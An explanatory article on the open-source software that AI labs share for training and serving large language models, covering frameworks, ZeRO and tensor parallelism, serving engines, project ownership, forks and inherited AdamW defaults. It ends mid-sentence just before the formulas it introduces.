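# Shared open-source software for training and serving large models

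## What the shared software is and what each part does

Companies that compete to build large language models train and run them with much of the same open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read, copy and change. The best-known projects are PyTorch and JAX, which engineers use to write models; Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, which spread the training of one model over many chips; FlashAttention, a fast routine for an operation that takes a lot of computation on long texts; and vLLM and SGLang, which run finished models for users. Some of these projects began in university laboratories, others at Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

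A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the model predicts text well. Serving, also called inference, runs the model to answer requests without changing the weights.

### One batch of text through a training step

Each training step uses one batch of text. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) trained a model on batches of 512 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Today's runs use much larger batches. A tokenizer library, such as OpenAI's tiktoken, Google's SentencePiece or Hugging Face's Tokenizers, splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose design Shoeybi and colleagues followed, had a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Most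 vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges frequent neighbouring symbols into longer ones. The tokenizer turns each 512-passage batch into a table of integers with 512 rows and 1,024 columns. This table is a tensor, a block of numbers with any number of dimensions, and almost everything that follows operates on tensors.

The next part is the framework, the library in which engineers write the model and which computes its gradients. PyTorch and JAX are the main frameworks. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token at each position in each passage by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A loss function combines the prediction errors into a single number, the loss. The framework records the operations that produced the loss, then works back through them using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at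 which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. Adam, for years the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It changes each weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so weights whose gradients fluctuate change less. PyTorch includes Adam and ready-made model layers. JAX has a deliberately small core, as Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* explains, and engineers add Flax for layers and Optax for optimizers.

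The framework uses kernels for most of the heavy arithmetic. These are small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU (the graphics processor that has become the standard AI chip) or another AI chip such as Google's TPU. One kernel multiplies matrices, and another computes attention, the operation that adds information from other tokens to each token's representation. FlashAttention is a family of attention kernels that avoid writing the full table of token-to-token scores to the chip's main memory.

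Between the framework and the chip there may also be a compiler, which turns framework code into instructions for a particular chip. JAX uses a compiler called XLA. JAX records a function's operations as a graph, and XLA converts the graph into a form that does not yet depend on any chip. XLA then fuses neighbouring operations so that intermediate results do not have to be written to memory and read back. A separate back end for each kind of chip produces the machine code. PyTorch's compiler is torch.compile, but users can also skip compilation and launch kernels one after another. Google Cloud presents its compiler-first design as an alternative to ecosystems that rely on hand-written kernels, though the difference is one of degree because Google's own stack includes Pallas, a JAX extension for writing kernels by hand, and Tokamax, a collection of kernels that Google maintains.

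Suppose 64 chips share the work. The simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and receives 8 of the 512 passages. If 8 passages at once don't fit in its memory, the chip processes them in micro-batches, say four of two passages each, and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. The 64 chips must then average their gradients to keep their copies of the model identical. They do this through a communication library, which on NVIDIA hardware is usually NVIDIA's NCCL. The operation is an all-reduce, which sums a tensor across chips and gives every chip the total. PyTorch uses NCCL through its own layer. Version 2.15, released in October 2026, made a rewritten version of that layer the default, according to PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements*, though a setting restores the old one.

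The order in which chips add numbers can change the total, because chips store each number in a fixed number of bits and round whatever does not fit. In fp16, a 16-bit format, the available numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart. Suppose a chip adds 2,048, 1 and 1 from left to right. The first sum should be 2,049, which fp16 cannot represent, so the chip rounds it down to 2,048 under the standard rule for ties. The second 1 is lost in the same way. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050, which is correct. Kernels commonly keep running totals in 32 bits, where the same loss begins only at about 16.8 million, so the errors are smaller but do not disappear. A gradient is a sum over many tokens and then over many chips. Two kernels, or two versions of a communication library, may group those additions differently and return slightly different gradients even though neither contains a mistake.

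### Why one chip is not enough

Plain data parallelism requires every chip to hold everything that training needs. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out how much that is. They assumed mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits for speed but keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are so small that a 16-bit weight would round them away. With Adam, each parameter then takes up:

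- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for the running average of the gradient and 4 for that of its square

The total is 16 bytes per parameter. For GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the weights alone take 3 GB and the full training state takes at least 24 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 TB. The 2019 GPUs in the paper had 32 GB of memory. NVIDIA's B300, a recent data-centre GPU, has 288 GB, about a quarter of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs. The figure per parameter depends on the training recipe (32-bit gradients would raise it to 18 bytes), but no common recipe brings the larger model's total close to the memory of a single GPU.

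The 16 bytes also exclude activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take about 60 GB for GPT-2 with 32 passages of roughly a thousand tokens. Discarding most of them and recomputing them during the backward pass reduces this to about 8 GB but increases computation by about a third.

A distributed training library splits one training run across many chips. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft released, is one, and its best-known component is ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer). On 64 chips, ZeRO splits the optimizer state into 64 shards and assigns one to each chip, so that the chips don't all store the same full copy. ZeRO has three stages, and the user chooses how many to apply. The table applies the formulas of Rajbhandari and colleagues to a model with 70 billion parameters on 64 chips.

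| Stage | What the chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip | Numbers each chip exchanges per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ZeRO | nothing | 1,120 GB | 140 billion |
| 1 | optimizer state, including the 32-bit weights | 293 GB | 140 billion |
| 2 | optimizer state and gradients | 155 GB | 140 billion |
| 3 | optimizer state, gradients and 16-bit weights | 17.5 GB | 210 billion |

ZeRO's stages 1 and 2 save a lot of memory with no extra communication because they run the optimizer between the two halves of an all-reduce. In the first half, a reduce-scatter, each chip ends up with the finished sum for its own share of the gradients, which is exactly what it needs to update its own share of the weights. In the second half, an all-gather, the chips would normally pass these sums around until each had all of them. With ZeRO, they pass around the updated weights instead, which takes the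 same amount of traffic.

At stage 3, no chip keeps the whole model. Just before the forward pass reaches a layer, the chips that own that layer's weights send them to the other chips, which use them and then discard them. The chips send the weights again for the backward pass. Together with the reduce-scatter of the gradients, this makes three transfers of the model's size per step, compared with two in plain data parallelism.

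In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues built and tested only the first two stages, along with ways to reduce activation memory. They trained models of 100 billion parameters on 400 GPUs at more than 15 petaflops (15 thousand trillion operations a second) in total. They also calculated that a model of a trillion parameters would fit in the memory of 1,024 GPUs, but said that training it might take over a year on the hardware of the day. The scheme has spread well beyond DeepSpeed, and PyTorch now includes its own version of full sharding, called FSDP. In exact arithmetic, ZeRO computes the same update as plain data parallelism, but on real chips it can group the additions differently, with the rounding effects described above.

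### Splitting one layer between chips

ZeRO divides storage, but each chip still performs every operation of every layer on its own passages. Megatron-LM, a library from NVIDIA, divides the operations across chips, a technique now known as tensor parallelism. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates attention with a second type of block. This block multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix B. Shoeybi and colleagues looked for a way to split A and B across chips while exchanging as little data as possible.

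As a small example of the method, let the input be (1, 2), let A have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let B be the column (2, 5). The original method used the GeLU function, but to keep the arithmetic easy, this example uses a simpler relative that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. On a single chip, multiplying the input by A gives (3, −1), the function changes this to (3, 0), and multiplying by B gives 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6.

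Two chips split A by columns and B by rows. Chip 1 takes the column (1, 1) of A and the entry 2 of B. It computes 3, leaves it unchanged, and multiplies it by 2 to get 6. Chip 2 takes the column (1, −1) and the entry 5. It computes −1, replaces it with 0, and multiplies that by 5 to get 0. Adding the two chips' results gives 6, the right answer, and the chips exchange no data before that sum.

Cutting A by rows gives the wrong output unless the chips add their results before the function as well as after B. Chip 1 would hold the input's first number and the row (1, 1), and get (1, 1). Chip 2 would hold the second number and the row (1, −1), and get (2, −2). If each chip applies the function before they add, the sum is (3, 1) instead of (3, 0), and the final output is 11. A nonlinear function of a sum can differ from the sum of the function's values, so cutting A by columns and B by rows works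 because no chip applies the function to a partial sum.

Attention can be split just as easily. It consists of several heads that work independently, so each chip computes some of the heads in full, and splitting the next matrix by rows again requires only one summation. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model of 80 layers needs 320 for every micro-batch. Shoeybi and colleagues also split the vocabulary. Each chip scores its own part of the 50,257 entries, and merging this step with the loss calculation avoids sending all the scores for every position across the network. These changes required a few added lines in an existing PyTorch model and no new compiler. They trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, with each copy of the model split across eight, and kept 76% of the efficiency of a smaller model on one GPU.

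Tensor parallelism requires constant communication between GPUs. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model with Megatron-LM across two machines, each GPU reached about 5 teraflops, under 5% of its peak. They were arguing for their own method, ZeRO, but the slowdown occurs because links between machines are much slower than links inside one. They proposed using tensor parallelism among the 16 GPUs inside each machine and ZeRO across 64 machines. Large runs can add pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on successive chips and streams micro-batches through them so that the later chips do not sit idle while the first ones work.

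### One request through a served model

After training, the engineers save the weights to files, often in a format called Safetensors, and load them into a serving engine, the software that runs a trained model to answer requests. Serving doesn't need gradients or optimizer state, so the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, an eighth of what training needed. Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, can reduce that further.

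A request arrives as text. The engine converts it into numbered tokens with the same tokenizer that prepared the training data, because each number must stand for the same piece of text as it did in training. A scheduler then batches the request with those of other users. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes continuous batching, in which the scheduler admits new requests as soon as others finish instead of waiting for the whole batch. The model runs a forward pass over the entire prompt and produces probabilities for the next token. The engine picks a token, runs another forward pass for that token, and repeats until the answer is complete, while the tokenizer library turns the numbers back into text.

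Each new token must attend to all the earlier ones, so the engine saves the earlier tokens' intermediate results in a KV cache, which can take up a lot of memory. vLLM became known for PagedAttention, which reduces wasted memory by letting the engine store this cache in scattered pieces (SiliconANGLE, *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM*, 2026).

Serving engines and training libraries are different programs, but they use much of the same underlying software and techniques. The documentation for vLLM, a serving engine, lists FlashAttention among its kernels and tensor parallelism among its methods for splitting a model across chips. vLLM also runs on top of PyTorch, which lets it use chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon, according to the PyTorch Foundation. Google offers vLLM as the serving component of its JAX stack.

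Some labs write their own engines, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did with DeepInfer. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that vLLM generates tokens from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model at a rate within 6% of DeepInfer's. That figure comes from the vLLM project. If it holds generally, a lab gains little speed by building its own engine instead of downloading vLLM.

### Who started, owns and maintains each project

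| Project | Part of the stack | Where it began | Who looks after it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | framework, with compiler | Facebook, now Meta | PyTorch Foundation |
| JAX and XLA | framework; compiler | Google | Google |
| FlashAttention | kernels | Stanford University | Tri Dao's research group |
| Helion | language for writing kernels | Meta | PyTorch Foundation |
| NCCL | communication library | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
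| Megatron-LM | distributed training library | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| DeepSpeed | distributed training library | Microsoft | PyTorch Foundation |
| Ray | coordination of programs across machines | UC Berkeley | PyTorch Foundation |
| Safetensors | file format for weights | Hugging Face | PyTorch Foundation |
| vLLM | serving engine | UC Berkeley | PyTorch Foundation; company: Inferact |
| SGLang | serving engine | LMSYS, a research nonprofit | its contributors; company: RadixArk |

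The PyTorch Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects for whole industries. Meta transferred legal ownership of PyTorch to the foundation in September 2022. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised to keep business decisions separate from technical ones and said the move would not change PyTorch's code or the way its developers worked. Meta also said it would keep using PyTorch as its main framework.

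The PyTorch Foundation at first hosted only PyTorch. In May 2025 it announced that it would become an umbrella for several projects and that its Technical Advisory Council had accepted vLLM and DeepSpeed (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). Ray followed in October 2025; Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* credits it with more than 237 million downloads. Helion and Safetensors joined in April 2026, which It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors* describes as a step towards keeping the community in control of technical direction. The foundation now hosts a framework (PyTorch), a distributed training library (DeepSpeed), a serving engine (vLLM) and the file format that carries weights from training to serving (Safetensors). The cloud providers Nebius and Nscale and the retail-software company Shopify became Platinum members of the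 foundation in October 2026.

JAX, XLA and Megatron-LM have no neutral owner. Google describes XLA as its own compiler and backs the libraries around JAX. NVIDIA publishes Megatron-LM, which includes Megatron Core, a set of building blocks designed to work with NVIDIA's other libraries. The project became more open in December 2025, when all development and testing of Megatron Core moved to the public repository, according to NVIDIA's *Megatron LM*. FlashAttention is a much smaller project, which Tri Dao and four co-authors published in 2022. Dao's group still maintains the main repository.

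Investors have put large sums into the serving engines. Several of vLLM's core maintainers launched Inferact in January 2026 with $150 million, at a valuation of $800 million. SiliconANGLE expects the company to sell a managed version of vLLM. In a statement that StorageNewsletter (2026) reprinted, Inferact says it will contribute its optimizations back to the public project. Ying Sheng and others created SGLang in 2023, and in May 2026 Sheng and Banghua Zhu launched RadixArk with $100 million, some of it from AMD and from NVIDIA's venture arm. RadixArk's launch announcement names Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab among the organisations that run SGLang. RadixArk has a commercial interest in that list, which does not specify which models each organisation serves with SGLang, but the list does include direct rivals. Similarly, PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future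 of Open Source AI* reports that developers used Ray in building Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The maintainers decide what the code contains, whoever owns the name, and they change it fast. PyTorch had three releases in the third quarter of 2026, and vLLM has one every two weeks. Simpson writes that vLLM's maintainers recently rewrote the component that executes the model and then deleted the old one, about 37,000 lines, and that version 0.34 will be the first without it.

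## What it means for a lab to depend on shared code

The faults a lab shares with other labs depend on which projects it uses and on how code gets from each public project (which engineers call "upstream") into the lab's own systems. Two labs may both train with Megatron-LM, one on last week's public code and the other on a copy that its engineers have been changing for three years. A mistake that NVIDIA makes in the public code today could reach the first lab within days and might never reach the second.

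### Five kinds of dependence

A lab can run upstream code as released and install each new version soon after it comes out. It can pin a version, staying on an exact release or commit (a saved state of the code) until the team decides to update, and add a few patches of its own. It can keep a fork, its own copy of the whole project, which its engineers change separately, merging in upstream changes when they want them. Engineers can also copy a fragment, such as a single function, into their own program, or take no code and write their own version of a published algorithm.

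Suppose a library's January release has a bug in its attention kernel. The March release fixes it, but also adds a bug to the optimizer and changes a default setting. In April, a lab that installs every release has the optimizer bug and the new default. A lab that pinned the January release still has the attention bug and the old default. If its engineers noticed the fix and applied it as a patch, they have neither bug. A lab that forked the library in February has the attention bug until it merges the March changes. It then gets the fix, the optimizer bug and the new default together, unless someone separates the changes. A lab that copied the attention kernel in February will keep the attention bug indefinitely, since library updates don't change the copy. A lab that wrote its own kernel from a published description has neither bug, though it may have made mistakes of its own.

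| What the lab does | Does an upstream bug reach it? | Does an upstream fix? | Does an upstream default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs upstream code as released | yes, with the next update | yes, with the next update | yes, unless engineers set another value |
| Runs a pinned version with patches | only if that version has it | only as a patch, or when the team moves the pin | yes, as it stood in that version |
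| Keeps a fork | if it predates the split or arrives in a merge | only if engineers merge it | yes, as it stood at the split or the last merge |
| Copies a fragment | only if it is in the copied lines | no, unless someone remembers where the lines came from | only values in the copied lines |
| Rewrites a published algorithm | not a coding mistake, but a flaw in the algorithm would | only a correction to the algorithm | only values that the publication gives |

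Most labs have several of these relations at once, one for each component. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained the public base model GLM-4.5-Air into a finished assistant. The team froze its software in a container image, a bundle that always contains the same versions. It pinned Megatron-LM and SGLang to exact commits and applied a small set of patches whenever it built the image, so that it could carry fixes without forking either project. PyTorch was at version 2.9.1, six minor releases behind version 2.15 of October 2026. Bugs introduced in later releases therefore could not have affected Rufus-Air, but it also lacked later fixes unless someone had applied them to the older version. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, the team adapted slime, a public library from the group that released GLM-4.5.

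A lab can also depend on shared code indirectly. The Amazon team's version of slime uses Megatron-LM to update the weights and SGLang to generate the answers that it scores. An engineer who installs such a library will run both projects, and PyTorch underneath them, but may never have chosen either one.

### An old fork and a rewritten kernel

Some cases fit the scheme less neatly, such as a lab that forked a training library in 2022 and has not merged an upstream change since. It nominally keeps a fork, but because it receives nothing new from upstream, it is closer to a lab that copied a very large fragment. It still has every bug from before the split that its engineers have not found, but none that upstream added later. If someone discovers in 2026 that a line from 2021 is wrong, both the public project and the old fork contain the error, but a fix to the public project does not reach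 the fork automatically. The lab's engineers have to hear of the bug, recognise the line in code they have since rearranged, and repair it by hand.

The old fork still depends on shared code, because it calls PyTorch, a communication library and a compiler. If the lab updates those, it takes in their new bugs and defaults, and eventually an update breaks the old code. If the lab freezes them too, it may be unable to use new chips. Where such a lab belongs in the scheme depends more on whether its engineers still merge upstream changes and how many of the original lines remain than on how the copy began.

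The other hard case is a kernel that an engineer writes from a paper without looking at anyone's code. The kernel can't inherit coding mistakes from the original implementation, but it can inherit choices made in the paper. For example, several labs now use the Muon optimizer instead of Adam for most of a model's weight matrices. Muon adjusts each update so that all its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches in different directions, end up close to 1. It does this by repeatedly replacing each singular value x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵. Keller Jordan, who published Muon in 2024, chose a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.

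According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's implementation uses those same three published default numbers for the first eight of its ten steps. They raise small values quickly but do not settle at 1. A singular value of exactly 1, for example, becomes 3.4445 − 4.7750 + 2.0315 = 0.70. For the last two steps, DeepSeek switches to 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1 and so leave a value of 1 unchanged. Changes to the algorithm also spread through papers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes applying Muon to each attention head separately, and notes that Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had also found this better. If that idea had a hidden flaw, all three Chinese labs would have it even if they shared no code.

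A paper also leaves details open, and two programs that both follow it can behave differently. *GLM-5* (2026) reports an example from Zhipu's model, which uses a form of attention that DeepSeek published. In it, a small scoring component selects the 2,048 earlier entries most relevant to each new token. Programs can differ in how they make this selection, for instance in which entry they keep when two tie for the last place. SGLang's fast routine was non-deterministic, so it could return different selections for the same input. When Zhipu trained with routines of this kind, the model's performance fell sharply after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. The engineers switched to torch.topk, PyTorch's ordinary function, which is slightly slower but always returns the same result for the same input.

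Even a kernel written from scratch needs a compiler, and usually a reference to test it against. DeepSeek writes many kernels in TileLang, a public kernel language, and compares them with versions hand-written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. It also aligned TileLang's rules with those of NVIDIA's compiler so that the two versions could give bitwise identical results. Such comparisons are good at catching mistakes in the new kernel. But if the reference is wrong, engineers who insist on an exact match will reproduce its mistake, so a bug in upstream code can spread to a kernel that contains none of that code.

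### What it costs to keep a fork

Old forks become outdated because synchronising them with the original code takes steady work. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has described doing this work for AuroraGPT, the language models it trains on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel GPUs. The team started with a fork of Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, because no other framework could train at that scale on Intel chips with the features it needed. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) explains that by early 2026 the fork took more work to maintain than it was worth, and the team moved to torchtitan, a newer PyTorch project for large training runs.

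Torchtitan also needed changes for Intel chips, so the team had to fork it too, and this time the upstream code was changing quickly. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, counts 46 synchronisations in seven weeks, almost one a day, and calls the burden the "fork tax". Each synchronisation could change the sequence of random numbers and therefore the training run. After each one, the team runs 50 training steps with randomness fixed and checks that the loss, the size of the gradient and the peak memory use exactly match a stored baseline. If any of them differs, the engineers find the upstream change responsible and fix the problem before using the new code.

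This test caught a bug in an upstream change of April 27, 2026. An untrained model assigns roughly equal probability to every token, so AuroraGPT's first loss should be about 12.45, the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size of 256,128 tokens. With tensor parallelism across two chips, the new code reported 1.07. The correct loss was 12.84, but the software had divided it by 12, the number of data-parallel groups, without first adding up the groups' losses. The gradients were correct and the model would have trained normally, so someone looking only at the shape of the loss curve might not have noticed the error. Foreman and colleagues reported the bug upstream and added a workaround to their own code.

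All this work hardly changed the model. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with torchtitan had a loss within about 0.02 of the old fork's at the same number of tokens, which is no more than the usual variation between runs. The team gained code that others maintain, with support for newer kinds of parallelism and model design. Synchronising less often would have meant less work each week, but each merge would have brought in more changes, making the cause of a failed test harder to find.

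Some projects reduce the need for forks by letting users attach their own code at certain points. Slime lets users replace the part that generates and scores answers, and *GLM-5* credits this with avoiding a separate fork for each type of task. The Rufus-Air team used Strands Agents, Amazon's public library for models that use tools, without changing its main loop. They attached functions that run at set moments, such as just before a call to the model. They still depend on the library, but they have far less code to reconcile when it changes than they would with a fork.

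### What labs have disclosed

There is little evidence of how much the best-known closed models depend on shared code, and most of it is incidental. In a 2025 conversation about training GPT-4.5, transcribed by Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on AI computing, OpenAI staff said that they were "mostly using Triton kernels" and fell back to PyTorch operations in corner cases where speed mattered little. OpenAI itself released Triton, an open-source language for writing GPU kernels. The remark covers only GPT-4.5, which is several generations behind OpenAI's current models.

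What is known about Anthropic comes from its report on three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In *Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and notes that its code examples use JAX. Those examples illustrated a fault specific to TPUs, so they don't show whether Anthropic also uses JAX on the other chips or for training.

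Other companies have named some of their software, though seldom for their newest models. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini list JAX and Pathways, its system for coordinating work across many chips. Meta, which said in 2022 that PyTorch would remain its main framework, trained Llama 3 with its own fork of NVIDIA's NCCL. Lockwood notes that xAI used JAX to train Grok-1, but that model dates from 2023. In early 2025, Moonshot used Megatron and vLLM together for reinforcement learning on Kimi k1.5. That year, Alibaba's Qwen team named Megatron, SGLang and vLLM as examples of engines whose small numerical differences it had to work around. ByteDance uses PyTorch, DeepSpeed and Megatron together with internal runtimes. It also publishes verl, a reinforcement learning library on which Amazon engineers had built an earlier framework, according to Chang and colleagues.

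NVIDIA uses the software it gives away. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Audex, a model for text and sound whose simple design makes it compatible with Megatron-LM and vLLM. Its vocabulary has 204,805 entries. The team added 507 unused rows to the table that stores them, bringing it to 205,312 rows, a multiple of 512, so that Megatron-LM could divide the table among chips.

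| Lab | Documented | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Triton kernels and some PyTorch operations for GPT-4.5 | versions used; software behind later models |
| Anthropic | JAX in serving code; three kinds of chip | training software; framework on each chip |
| Google | JAX and Pathways for Gemini in 2025 | how far internal copies differ from public ones |
| Meta | PyTorch; a fork of NCCL for Llama 3 | software behind current models |
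| xAI | JAX for Grok-1; SGLang, according to RadixArk | current training software; which models SGLang serves |
| Amazon | pinned Megatron-LM and SGLang, adapted slime, for Rufus-Air | software behind its other models |
| NVIDIA | Megatron-LM for Audex, which is also compatible with vLLM | how far internal copies differ from public ones |
| DeepSeek | own frameworks and kernels, with TileLang and parts of PyTorch | exact versions and local changes |
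| Zhipu AI | slime for GLM-5's post-training; torch.topk | exact versions and local changes |
| Moonshot AI | Megatron and vLLM for Kimi k1.5; Muon | software behind Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Megatron, SGLang and vLLM named as examples in 2025 | which models use which engine |
| ByteDance | PyTorch, DeepSpeed, Megatron and internal runtimes | how much of each its engineers have rewritten |

Only the Rufus-Air team gives exact commits, which are needed to work out whether a lab's code contained a particular bug. For the other labs in the table, an outsider can tell that a bug in Megatron-LM or JAX might have affected them, but can't confirm that it did.

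### How far a lab's own systems insulate it

Among the labs that have described their software, DeepSeek comes closest to avoiding upstream bugs by writing its own systems. It replaced cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, with its own DeepGEMM throughout, because cuBLAS could not guarantee that a token's result stays bitwise identical whatever else is in the batch. It also designed its own KV cache layout, since V4 mixes kinds of attention that do not fit PagedAttention's assumptions. Most layers of V4.1-Flash need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate a token, and many of these come from DeepGEMM and FlashMLA, another of DeepSeek's libraries. A bug in cuBLAS's matrix multiplication or in vLLM's cache manager should not affect the models that DeepSeek serves itself.

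DeepSeek still uses a good deal of shared code, however. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the model's design would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, and that TileLang kernels replaced the vast majority of them, but not all. DeepSeek's training framework uses TorchFX, a part of PyTorch, to trace the model's computation and decide what to recompute in the backward pass. It also uses a modified form of ZeRO. Ordinary ZeRO can split a weight matrix between chips, but the Muon optimizer needs the whole gradient matrix to compute an update, so DeepSeek assigns complete matrices to each chip and pads the shares to equal size. The padding usually takes less than 10% extra memory.

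OpenAI's kernels depend on shared code in a similar way. PyTorch's torch.compile also generates Triton code for GPUs, so a fault in the Triton compiler could affect both OpenAI's hand-written kernels and the models of PyTorch users who have never written a kernel. A bug in torch.sum, one of the PyTorch operations that OpenAI kept for corner cases, caused rare crashes in the GPT-4.5 run. InfoQ (2025) reported that a latent bug in the XLA compiler affected requests to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

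The claim that frontier labs are insulated therefore holds for many kernels and some serving engines, but is much weaker for the compilers, languages and frameworks underneath. Custom code also has fewer users, so fewer people are likely to find its bugs. Labs sometimes publish their custom code, and any rival that installs it takes on its bugs too. DeepSeek, for example, has published DeepGEMM, which includes a kernel that overlaps communication with computation. In DeepSeek's tests, that kernel made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives.

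## Default settings that pass from the software into the models

Library functions use default values for settings that engineers leave alone. These values can become inherited defaults, which are design choices that a model has because the software supplied them and nobody changed them.

Labs can share a setting for reasons other than a common software default. DeepSeek uses Keller Jordan's published coefficients in its Muon optimizer, and its engineers could have typed them into any library. Many labs round matrix dimensions up to multiples of 64 or 128 because GPUs multiply such matrices faster, and a lab that wrote all its own code would probably do so too. A choice copied from a paper changes when someone at the lab finds a better one, and a choice that the hardware favours may change with the chips. An inherited default can change because a library's maintainers edited one line, or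 stay unsuitable for years because nobody looks at it.

Software supplies rules as well as default values. A default value is a number in a function's list of arguments, where engineers can see it, and labs often override it. A rule is the arithmetic that the function does with those numbers. Often no argument controls the rule, so an engineer can replace every value and still inherit the rule. Labs have both overridden values and inherited rules with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that they have used for many of the best-known language models.

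### The AdamW values that labs replace

AdamW needs a learning rate, which scales every update, and four other numbers. Two betas control how slowly old steps fade from the running averages of the gradient and its square. Epsilon is a tiny number added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Weight decay sets how strongly each step pulls the weights towards zero.

PyTorch's default values for the AdamW optimizer are in *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*. Optax, the optimizer library for JAX, has the same betas and epsilon but a much smaller default weight decay. Keras, another widely used library, has a third set of defaults, listed in *AdamW*. Labs that train language models change most of these values. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) gives the official settings for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek has published its own.

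| Where the values come from | Betas | Epsilon | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 0.9 and 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| Optax default | 0.9 and 0.999 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 |
| Keras default | 0.9 and 0.999 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.004 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.9 and 0.95 | not listed | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash | 0.9 and 0.95 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1 |

At the same learning rate, a team that kept the default weight decay for AdamW would apply 100 times as much of it in PyTorch as in Optax.

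Lowering the second beta from 0.999 to 0.95 shortens the optimizer's memory of squared gradients from roughly 1,000 steps to 20, and several teams have found that a lower value prevents sudden jumps in the loss. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimizer settings of prominent language models. Most entries that give a second beta have 0.95, including GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and only one has 0.999, the libraries' default. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) calls 0.9 and 0.95 "standard defaults", although none of PyTorch, Optax and Keras uses that pair by default. MosaicML made 0.95 the default in its Composer library, citing community practice, so in this case the labs' practice passed into the software.

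An epsilon that suits small models can be too large for bigger ones. If a weight's gradients are steadily around 10⁻⁸, the denominator is also about 10⁻⁸ before epsilon is added, so an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ doubles it and halves the update. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) saw gradients fall to about this size in a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Reducing epsilon to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. They used a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal, so the experiment doesn't show that 10⁻⁸ damages ordinary runs. DeepSeek's epsilon of 10⁻²⁰ is small enough to remove the risk.

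### The rule that stays

AdamW was developed because an earlier default was poor. Training can pull weights towards zero either by shrinking each weight by a small fraction at every step or by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, known as L2 regularization. The two methods can be made equivalent with plain gradient descent, but *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they cannot with Adam, and that common libraries offered only the L2 version, often under the name "weight decay".

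Suppose two weights have the same value, but the first usually has gradients of about 10 and the second about 0.1. L2 regularization adds the same amount to both gradients. Adam then divides by about 10 for the first weight and about 0.1 for the second, so it shrinks the second 100 times as strongly. Loshchilov and Hutter took the shrinkage out of the gradient and applied it directly to the weights. This reduced test error on image classification by 15% in relative terms.

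PyTorch and other libraries adopted AdamW, but with a different formula. Let *s* be the schedule multiplier, which typically rises to 1 early in training and then falls, and let *u* be Adam's update before scaling. The two rules are:

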